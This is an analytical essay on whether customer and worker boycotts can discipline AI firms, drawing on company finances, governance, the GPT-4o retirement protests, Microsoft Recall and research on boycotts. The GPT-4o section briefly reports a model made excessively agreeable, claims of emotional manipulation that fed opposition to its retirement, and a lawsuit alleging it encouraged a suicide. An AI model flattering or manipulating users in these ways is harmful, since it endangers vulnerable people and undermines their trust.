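# Can consumer or worker boycotts discipline AI firms' release and safety decisions?

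## What customers and workers can withhold, and who decides on releases

A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a firm's products to change its conduct. The word dates from a dispute in Ireland in 1880 between tenants and a land agent named Charles Boycott, whose labourers stopped work and whom local shops refused to serve. That campaign combined refusing to trade with refusing to work, which lawyers and scholars have since treated separately.

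Campaigners now use both consumer and worker boycotts against the companies that build artificial intelligence. QuitGPT, a 2026 campaign, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and employees of AI firms have signed open letters, protested at work and resigned. Some want stronger safeguards or slower releases. Others want fewer restrictions, such as customers who leave because a model refuses too many requests. The question is when withholding money or labor gives customers or workers power over what an AI firm releases, on what terms, and with what safety measures. It matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

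### Leaving and complaining

In a buycott, people deliberately buy from a firm to reward its conduct. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude for a political reason is boycotting one firm and buycotting the other. Workers can stage a walkout, a short collective stoppage that often lasts hours or a day. It reduces output only a little and serves mainly as a warning. A strike is a collective refusal to work until the employer meets a demand or the strikers call it off, so it reduces output for as long as it lasts. An employee who resigns in protest leaves permanently and makes the reason known. The firm loses a skilled person, but each employee can resign only once.

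The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee quits, and voice means staying and complaining. A manager who sees cancellations rise knows that something is wrong but not what, and the cause may simply be the price. A manager can learn the reason from voice, but can ignore it more easily if the speaker has nowhere else to go. Hirschman put the boycott on the border between the two, since boycotters leave, explain why, and promise to come back if the firm changes. He also observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its sharpest critics. Safety researchers at an AI lab face this dilemma, because a resignation may make the news but leaves one fewer person to object internally.

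### How a frontier lab earns its money

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they have no subscription fees to withhold. OpenAI told investors in November that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That leaves more than a billion people on the free service, who use computing power and bring in some advertising revenue. By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, compared with more than $40 billion for the whole company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). That is roughly a dollar a year per free user. Free users matter in other ways, since some later subscribe, but OpenAI loses very little revenue when they leave.

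Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. Developers and businesses mostly pay for what they use, measured in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Larger organisations sign enterprise contracts to buy AI services for their staff or their own products. Claude is also sold through resale, which lets companies buy it through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explained. Resale revenue overlaps with the other categories, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

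Anthropic's accounts are better documented because the company filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, of which about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Subscriptions were about 17% of revenue, and the consumer share was probably no higher, since organisations can buy subscriptions too. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, so together they paid Anthropic more than all its subscribers did.

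Anthropic's revenue has since grown greatly without becoming much less concentrated. It came to $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of that, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. In the first half of the year, some 11,900 customers who each spend at least $100,000 annually brought in 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Cloud resale made up 48% of revenue.

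OpenAI has published no such filing, but it told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has always relied more on consumers than Anthropic has. In August, however, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026), a brief Chinese news item. The company had expected a split of 60% consumer to 40% business early in the year, and parity only at the end of it. The item gives no exact current split, so the consumer share can be put only at somewhat under half. The two firms' totals are also hard to compare, because Anthropic counts the full price of a cloud sale as revenue and books the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's figures by billions.

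### Five decisions a campaign might target

A firm can't meet the demand to "make AI safer" with a single decision, because the demand covers at least five kinds of decision, which differ in who makes them and how much outsiders can see.

Permitted uses are the rules on what customers may do with a model. Executives set them with their lawyers and policy staff, and big buyers try to negotiate them. The general rules are public, but the terms of a large contract usually are not. In the best-known dispute over permitted uses, the customer that left was the US government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop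 using the models. The government, a very large buyer, was pressing Anthropic to loosen a safety policy, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when it filed its prospectus in October.

Availability means whether a product is on sale, to whom and where. Management normally decides this, and anyone with an account can check the result. Governments can also force a company to change availability. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic restored them once the department lifted the restrictions.

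The timing of a release is harder to observe because outsiders see the launch date but rarely the planned date. A delay for safety therefore looks the same to them as a delay for a software fault. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee getting them right.

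Each such decision depends on testing and safeguards. Staff design and run the tests and build the filters that block dangerous requests, while executives decide what result is good enough. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the filing, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Customers learn what the lab chooses to publish. Employees know far more, which is one reason their complaints carry more weight than cancelled subscriptions.

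The pace of training, meaning how fast a lab builds its next and more capable model, is the most consequential of the five and the most hidden. The chief executive and the board decide it, because it commits them to vast purchases of computing power. Outsiders rarely learn about it, and one of the few disclosures came after the fact, when the filing revealed a month-long pause in training, according to a headline in Hindustan Times. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down (quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, since it regards pacing as useful only if rivals do it too. If that reading is right, a campaign that asks one lab to slow down is asking for something the lab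 believes would hurt it without benefiting the world.

### Who can overrule management

At most listed companies, shareholders elect the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. A boycott can therefore work through investors who dislike the trouble it causes, though Anthropic has largely prevented investors from exerting this kind of pressure.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect four of the seven directors. Members of the public can buy only Class A stock, whose holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). However,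 if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders, which gives public investors some influence. The founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

The trust is the nearest thing to an outside check, but its power is indirect. Its trustees pick most of the people who supervise the managers but, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, have no authority over daily management or strategy. Employees other than the founders also get a class of stock, with votes "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In thezvi's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, but the employees' votes give them no say over a particular release.

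Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells the products. Angry customers of either firm cannot expect shareholders to vote a safety policy in or out.

### Why a share sale still matters

Investors without votes can still refuse to buy, or offer less. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each, and that about 956 million of these were new shares whose proceeds went to the company. Each dollar on the share price therefore raised about $950 million for Anthropic before fees, more than its subscribers paid in all of 2025. In the weeks before such a sale, a story that unsettles large customers can cost a firm far more than those customers pay it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending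 backlash before IPO* (2026) made a similar point in June, when companies were starting to balk at what they spent on AI.

The sensitivity continues after listing day. Staff cannot sell most of their shares for up to 180 days, so a falling price hurts employees, whom a lab struggles to keep. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases but has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it may well need investors again. Much of that spending is fixed, while most revenue depends on use.

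It is less clear how much reputation affects the share price. Anthropic warned investors that its disputes with the government could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors, but lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what executives fear. The shares rose more than 34% on their first day, while the Pentagon dispute was unresolved and a lawsuit from advocacy groups was pending. A share sale can make a firm more anxious about scandal, but also more reluctant to delay a model, because investors value growth. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". A company that kept that promise would resist a safety boycott as firmly as it resisted demands for faster releases. OpenAI aims to list in 2027.

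### When a firm gives way

A firm concedes when it expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. The losses from refusing are lost revenue, lost staff and damage to its standing with investors and recruits, each multiplied by its probability. The losses from conceding are lost contracts, delay and ground lost to rivals. Only losses that a concession would prevent count against refusing, so customers who would stay away regardless give the firm no reason to concede.

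In an invented example, a lab has $20 billion in yearly revenue, $4 billion of it from consumer subscriptions, and a share sale coming up. Campaigners demand that it hold back a new model for three months of outside testing.

| If the lab refuses | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of subscribers leave for six months | 5% × $4bn × ½ | $100m |
| Business customers worth $1bn a year may leave for a year | 20% chance × $1bn | $200m |
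| 30 researchers resign | 30 × $5m to replace each | $150m |
| The share sale may raise $2bn less | 10% chance × $2bn | $200m |
| Total | | $650m |

Suppose the delay would cost the lab $900 million in sales and another $300 million in customers who move to a rival. The lab refuses because this $1.2 billion total is more than it expects to lose by refusing. Doubling the number of subscribers who quit would add only $100 million to the expected loss from refusing, so the lab would still refuse. But if the chance of losing the business customers rose from 20% to 80%, that expected loss would reach $1.25 billion and the lab would agree to the delay. The campaigners could also ask for less. If they wanted only the publication of outside test results before launch, at a cost of $200 million, the original campaign would be strong enough.

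Managers do not work from a table like this, and even they would have to guess some of the entries. Lost revenue overstates the damage to a lab that is short of computing power, because the lab can sell the freed capacity to another customer. Founders who hold the controlling vote may also weigh their own convictions, which can make them more or less willing to concede. If they already wanted the change, they lose almost nothing by conceding, and a campaign may get credit for a decision it did not cause.

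## Choosing a target and a demand

Campaigners can't change how a lab earns its money or who holds voting power over it, but they can choose what to demand. The demand largely determines what the lab would lose by conceding. It also determines whether outsiders can tell that the lab has conceded.

### What makes a demand winnable

A demand is easier to win when it names one firm. Managers give way to stop a loss, and if campaigners blame a whole industry, no single firm can stop the loss by changing its own conduct. The demand should also concern one decision that somebody at the firm has the authority to make. Outsiders must be able to check whether the firm has complied, because otherwise campaigners don't know when to call off the boycott and the firm gains nothing by conceding. Meeting the demand should do the firm little harm. Participants also need a substitute that does most of what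 the firm's product does, or they will hurt themselves more than they hurt the firm.

The demand "Restore this product" does well on nearly all of these criteria. A single company withdrew the product and can restore it, and any customer can check within a minute whether it has. Complying mainly takes the computing power and staff time needed to keep an old model running. The demand does less well on substitutes, since no competitor sells what the protesters want. But they lose less than usual by cancelling, because the company has already taken away what they would miss.

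Boycotters can direct the demand "test more carefully" at a single firm, but it is otherwise a weak demand. It doesn't specify a decision, because testing involves many separate choices. Outsiders see little of that testing, so executives could announce a more thorough process and still launch every model on schedule. The commitment is also open-ended, because careful testing must sometimes delay or stop a launch, and executives can't know in advance how many launches it will affect. Participants can switch to a rival, but they can't tell whether the rival tests any better.

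Campaigners can rewrite the demand to ask, for example, that a named outside group get 30 days with the model before launch and publish a report. The lab then has one decision to make, with a visible date and a cost it can estimate. Winning this demand would achieve less, though, because the lab could still launch the model after a worrying report.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three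 other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and they had to select it as an older option.

The protesters were few but intense. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over the nine days around the removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). Few people wrote about moving to a competitor. Lai attributes this to many users believing that their companion existed only inside ChatGPT, so leaving would have meant losing it for good. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice with little threat of exit, though it came from paying customers.

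OpenAI (2026) later said it had reversed course because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The same post, dated 29 January 2026, announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Only paying subscribers could select it, so if OpenAI was counting all its users, the share among people who had the choice was higher. At the current ratio of about one paying customer to twelve users, it would be a little over 1%.

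Business customers got extra time, until 3 April, to use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it in their own software.

The second protest was bigger than the first, but it failed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in the August burst that preceded the reversal. The August protest had delayed the retirement by six months, but by February OpenAI could expect to lose few subscribers. It had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with adjustable warmth and tone, it gave two weeks' notice, and most subscribers had already moved to the newer models.

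### Whether the reversal weakened safety

The campaign to restore GPT-4o kept on sale a model that OpenAI had grounds to think less safe than its replacement, GPT-5. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o's answers excessively agreeable. It also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, as Wu recounts. Later in the month that OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their son's suicide. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon.

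*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on psychological safety across OpenAI's models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them until they actively oppose its retirement. If that is right, consumer pressure will tend to protect the models that please people most, including those that please them in harmful ways.

The damage was limited, though, because free users never got the model back, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever one the user had picked. Removing a model suddenly is also risky for people who rely on a chatbot in a crisis, which is an argument for giving notice even when the new model is safer.

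Some protesters then turned against the safeguards, in a campaign that many people would describe simply as customers wanting a product back. In 42% of the 27,560 posts where Wu found an explicit demand, users asked for access to GPT-4o, and in 21% they opposed interventions in its behaviour. The second category covers the switching and other safety mechanisms, but also ordinary configuration changes. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has so far checked only part of its work against human judgement.

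On balance, the reversal probably made ChatGPT somewhat less safe for some paying users for half a year. The number of people it harmed is unknown. Its effect on later models may matter more, because OpenAI says feedback on GPT-4o helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft's Recall feature shows that a safety demand can be just as concrete. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers due to go on sale on 18 June. It saved a picture of the user's screen to the computer every few seconds and used AI to make the pictures searchable. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

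Security researchers got hold of early versions of Recall. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that it kept the text it extracted from the screen in an unencrypted database, which malicious software on the machine could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied the database. Britain's data protection regulator said it was making enquiries.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that it would turn Recall off by default, require users to prove their identity before viewing the screenshots, and encrypt the database. On 13 June it removed the feature from the launch and said that volunteer testers would get it first. Testers received it in November 2024, and the general release followed in April 2025, with Recall still opt-in.

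This was not strictly a boycott, because nobody had yet been able to buy the computers and the critics relied mainly on a demonstration that anyone with the software could repeat. Customers were also only partly responsible for the postponement. A US government review board had strongly criticised Microsoft's security in April, and on the day of the postponement the company's president, Brad Smith, was answering questions about it in Congress.

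The critics turned "take security seriously" into two changes that anyone could check: turning the feature off by default and encrypting its data on disk. Microsoft could make both and still sell the computers on time. The concession also lasted longer than OpenAI's over GPT-4o, because Microsoft had built it into the product, while OpenAI had only agreed to keep supplying a model it wanted to drop.

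### Gary Marcus's boycott of everything

In September 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, proposed a far broader target in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus 2026). He starts from what the labs' own staff say. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting an AI that is far more capable than people to act as they intend. Marcus doesn't expect extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

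He argues that the labs are taking these risks without public consent or a serious plan to control them, and that the US government is too close to the industry to step in. He therefore looks to the public, and calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort". He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions reliably, and to stop giving it access to the internet. He would end the boycott once the labs had fixed these problems.

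Marcus expects the objection that China would carry on regardless, and replies that it is time to make a deal with China. He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote that if labs justify building something they consider dangerous by saying China will build it anyway, they had better be very sure that it will.

Thompson's point is good because it puts the burden of proof on the labs. The reply about a deal is weaker, because only governments can make one and Marcus has just explained that he has lost faith in his own. Neither of the two US–China summits of 2026 produced much on AI, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece sceptical of the Chinese threat. Marcus argued earlier, in *China has all but caught up*, that a free Chinese model was largely on a par with the best American ones. That supports his view that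 neither country can win the race, which is a reason for both to negotiate. But it also means that people who give up ChatGPT have a capable Chinese model to turn to, and switching to it would leave the problem unchanged.

The proposal fails most of the tests of a winnable demand. It targets several firms, and labs and critics could dispute for years whether its condition, trustworthiness, had been met. A lab that conceded would lose most of its business. People whose work now depends on generative AI would also have no substitute. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, welcomed a smaller version, a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. That would be easier to join, but it would not target the business sales that bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and about half of OpenAI's.

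Marcus does have a reason for favoring a broad boycott. If the danger lies in the technology, moving from one lab to another only changes who gets paid to create it.

### Rutger Bregman's case for a single target

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued the opposite in a LinkedIn post in early 2026, which members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated under the title *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. He said successful boycotts picked one target that was both symbolic and vulnerable, rather than fighting everything at once. He thought ChatGPT was both. He said OpenAI was losing money and market share, investors were watching its subscriber numbers, and switching took ten seconds. QuitGPT's organisers summarise the idea as "narrow and easy", according to Resist and Unsubscribe.

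Resist and Unsubscribe is a useful comparison because it targets much of the technology industry at once. It asks people to cancel services from Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Uber, OpenAI and others, and lists further companies that supply the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. A household that took part fully would have to replace its films, music, office software and perhaps its phone contract. The organisers make an exception for Instagram because they need it to spread the message.

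Bregman's evidence is thin. As one commenter on the forum pointed out, he offers a single example, the Montgomery bus boycott, and does not show that the boycott caused the result. The example also fits his argument less well than he allows. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's segregated buses for more than a year from December 1955. By April 1956 the bus company was ready to stop enforcing segregation, but the city went to court to prevent it. Segregated seating ended that December, after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in a lawsuit by four Black women. The boycotters had chosen a narrow target and got it to change its position, but the company did not control the decision.

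QuitGPT has a related weakness, which is that its target is narrow but its demands are broad. Bregman's reasons for leaving include a $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a Pentagon contract, ICE's use of a screening tool that runs on ChatGPT, and money spent against politicians who favour regulating AI. OpenAI could end the contract, but it cannot undo the donation, and no single step would satisfy everyone who left. Bregman is probably right that an easy action draws more people in, but that doesn't mean they can win any particular concession.

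### Whether every alternative is compromised

Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems at the University of Sydney, argues in *Independent Australia* that boycotting ChatGPT is an illusion because the alternatives are also tied to military use or other harms. Claude already runs in defence and intelligence systems, and the US reportedly used it in Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses drone footage, has used Google's technology, and Google faces lawsuits over Gemini's alleged part in a suicide. Microsoft sells cloud computing to militaries, and users of xAI's Grok have generated sexual abuse material with it. United Nations investigators found that Facebook played a "determining role" in spreading hatred before the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Ciriello concludes that switching moves money between firms in the same system and shifts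 the blame onto individuals. He would rather have governments break up the dominant platforms and build public, open-source alternatives.

The list is mostly fair, but Ciriello sets too high a standard for a substitute. For a boycott to put pressure on a firm, the alternative only needs to be better on the point in dispute. Someone who objects to domestic mass surveillance had a reason to prefer Anthropic in early 2026, when it was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for that, whatever else the military did with the model. Ciriello's own example also weakens his case. He grants that the Nestlé boycott of the 1970s changed the marketing of infant formula, but counts it as a failure because global agriculture stayed unequal, even though the boycotters' demand was about formula.

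His objection is much stronger where all the suppliers share the fault. People who oppose any military use of AI, or the race to build superintelligence, can stop using the products or run a small open model on their own computer, but they cannot express their opposition by switching from one frontier lab to another.

A supplier can also change after its new customers arrive, or just as they are arriving. This is roughly what happened with Anthropic.

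### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without specified protections. This might have forced it to pause while its competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that unilateral commitment, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). That month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and around the same time people were leaving ChatGPT for Claude on ethical grounds. These users were rewarding Anthropic for keeping its limits on permitted uses while it loosened its rules on the pace of development.

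Under the new version, Anthropic will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised public risk reports every three to six months, with outside evaluation in some circumstances, and safety efforts at least equal to its competitors'. It argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, denied that the revision was a U-turn. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, argued in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company had always cared too much about remote catastrophes and too little about present harms. She said it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

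The change caused trouble for Anthropic on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark, who campaigns to slow AI down, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up. About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*).

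The organisers charged that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it abandoned its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The share prospectus supports the first charge. As Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* noted, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The record on lobbying is more mixed. Exame points out that Anthropic asked for changes to one California bill in 2024 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that it publicly backed another in 2025.

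Anthropic had answered similar criticism earlier in the autumn. After a researcher resigned in September, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of its approach to legislation. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that had involved sacrifices for the company, including delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. The list is a serious answer to the claim that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the pause, since a firm can make such sacrifices and still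 keep the right to continue when it judges that continuing is dangerous.

The signatories asked people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they made no concrete request of investors or customers. This may be because they included both people who want AI to stop and people who want it to speed up, who would struggle to agree on what Anthropic should do next. The share sale went ahead at a price above the expected range, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, called it the largest on record. The sale's success is poor evidence that investors don't care about safety, since most had probably placed their orders before the statement appeared.

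A demand that Anthropic restore its 2023 commitment would name one firm and one decision, and anyone could check whether the text had been restored. But Anthropic would have to give up a lot to meet it, given its view of pausing unilaterally. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the company would keep the promise until it had to, and Anthropic has already withdrawn it once. Its customers would have a better chance of winning a smaller demand, such as an outside evaluation of every risk report instead of only some.

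## Setting the odds from studies of past boycotts

Roughly a quarter of the boycotts covered by America's national newspapers win a concession. Someone planning or facing a campaign against an AI firm can start from that figure and adjust it for what the boycotters demand, how many customers are likely to leave and the firm's other troubles. The figure is almost certainly too high for boycotts in general, because newspapers don't cover most of the ones that fail.

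### How often companies give in

Much of the evidence comes from Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of American corporations that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. *Brayden King*, an entry in Scholars Strategy Network's directory of academics, puts the share for the same study at 25%, and it isn't clear why the two figures differ.

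A later project supports the lower figure. King and two colleagues followed 300 randomly chosen companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500. The companies gave in to about 22% of the 210 boycotts they observed, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

King counted a concession when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands, so a promise that the company later broke would still count. Some of the concessions were also small. Toyota, for example, withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist and said it would spend more with minority-owned businesses.

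The count can miss slow changes. In the later project, the companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up a social responsibility committee or start publishing reports on the subject, and these steps tended to lead to further reforms. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for much of the 1980s and 1990s, so someone who judged the campaign against it after six months would have called it a failure. But Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and created a social responsibility committee in 2001.

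### Boycotts that newspapers miss

In a second study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King's research assistants searched five national newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 133 boycotts of listed companies over 16 years. By contrast, the anti-Trump campaign #GrabYourWallet launched boycotts of more than 50 companies in roughly its first 200 days, according to UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017). Newspapers evidently report only a fraction of the boycotts that people call.

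An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose activists call 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 200 of them, and 50 of those succeed. If only 3% of the other 800 succeed, that adds 24 successes. The success rate is 25% among the reported boycotts but about 7% overall.

The data are also biased somewhat in the other direction, because they leave out companies that give way in private before anyone announces a boycott. These companies have good reason not to publicize that they yielded, and nobody knows how many there are. I still expect the forgotten failures to outnumber them, since calling a boycott now takes one social media post.

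### Why publicity matters more than lost sales

King's 2008 study found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Falling sales before the boycott made no statistically significant difference. If managers conceded mainly to rescue revenue, companies with falling sales should have been the most likely to concede.

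In the 2011 study, King used the previous 239 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, predicted their return for the day of the boycott announcement and the day after, and subtracted the prediction from the actual return. On average, returns were 0.46 percentage points lower than predicted. Results varied so widely between companies that this average is only just distinguishable from zero.

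Continued coverage did more damage, as each earlier article about a boycott lowered the return around a new day of coverage by a further 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) simplified this to a fall of 0.7% for every day of coverage. That overstates the effect, because King estimated that share prices barely moved until several articles had accumulated. Few boycotts received that many. The average target received 0.59 follow-up articles in the five newspapers, and none received more than six.

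King also found that boycotts were more likely to win concessions if public figures supported them, and less likely if they had several targets. The second finding is better evidence for Rutger Bregman's advice to pick one target than the single example Bregman offered.

King counted only articles that appeared before a concession, so the concessions can't have caused the coverage. But shocking conduct could both attract journalists and embarrass managers into conceding. An organiser who gets more coverage for a less shocking grievance may therefore gain less than the correlation suggests.

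Publicity from a boycott can still work when sales hold up, because it reaches people who matter to the company but never joined the boycott, such as job applicants, suppliers, investors and regulators. The boycotters may not even be customers. *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, includes King's example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC. When the Earth Island Institute boycotted Heinz's StarKist tuna over the dolphins that died in fishing nets, it aimed to brand a wholesome food company as "the largest slaughterers of dolphins in the world". Its director didn't claim that the campaign would reduce revenue. In 1990, Heinz announced that it would stop buying tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins.

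A company can also protect its reputation without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that companies responded by publicising more of their good works, such as charitable giving and environmental projects, and did so more when the boycott drew more coverage. An AI firm could answer a demand to delay a model by announcing a research grant.

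The publicity effect may have weakened since King's data ended in 2005. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait, because boycotts had become so common that the public couldn't focus on any one for long.

### Why people don't join, or don't stay

A single customer's purchases are too small for a large company to notice. A ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month comes to $240 a year, or about one part in 170 million of OpenAI's annual revenue. If a boycott succeeds, people who kept their subscriptions benefit as much as those who canceled. A purely self-interested customer would therefore let others do the boycotting, which economists call free-riding.

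Andrew John and Jill Klein called this "the boycott puzzle" in a 2003 paper and looked for reasons people take part anyway. Some overestimate their own influence. Others want to express anger or avoid feeling complicit in what the company does. Anger tends to fade, but people who want to avoid complicity may stay away for years, whether or not the company is likely to change.

Boycotts also tend to attract people who were spending little, as the economist Philippe Delacote pointed out in 2009. The customers who buy most could hurt the company most by leaving, but they usually buy a lot because they value the product, so they also give up most by boycotting it.

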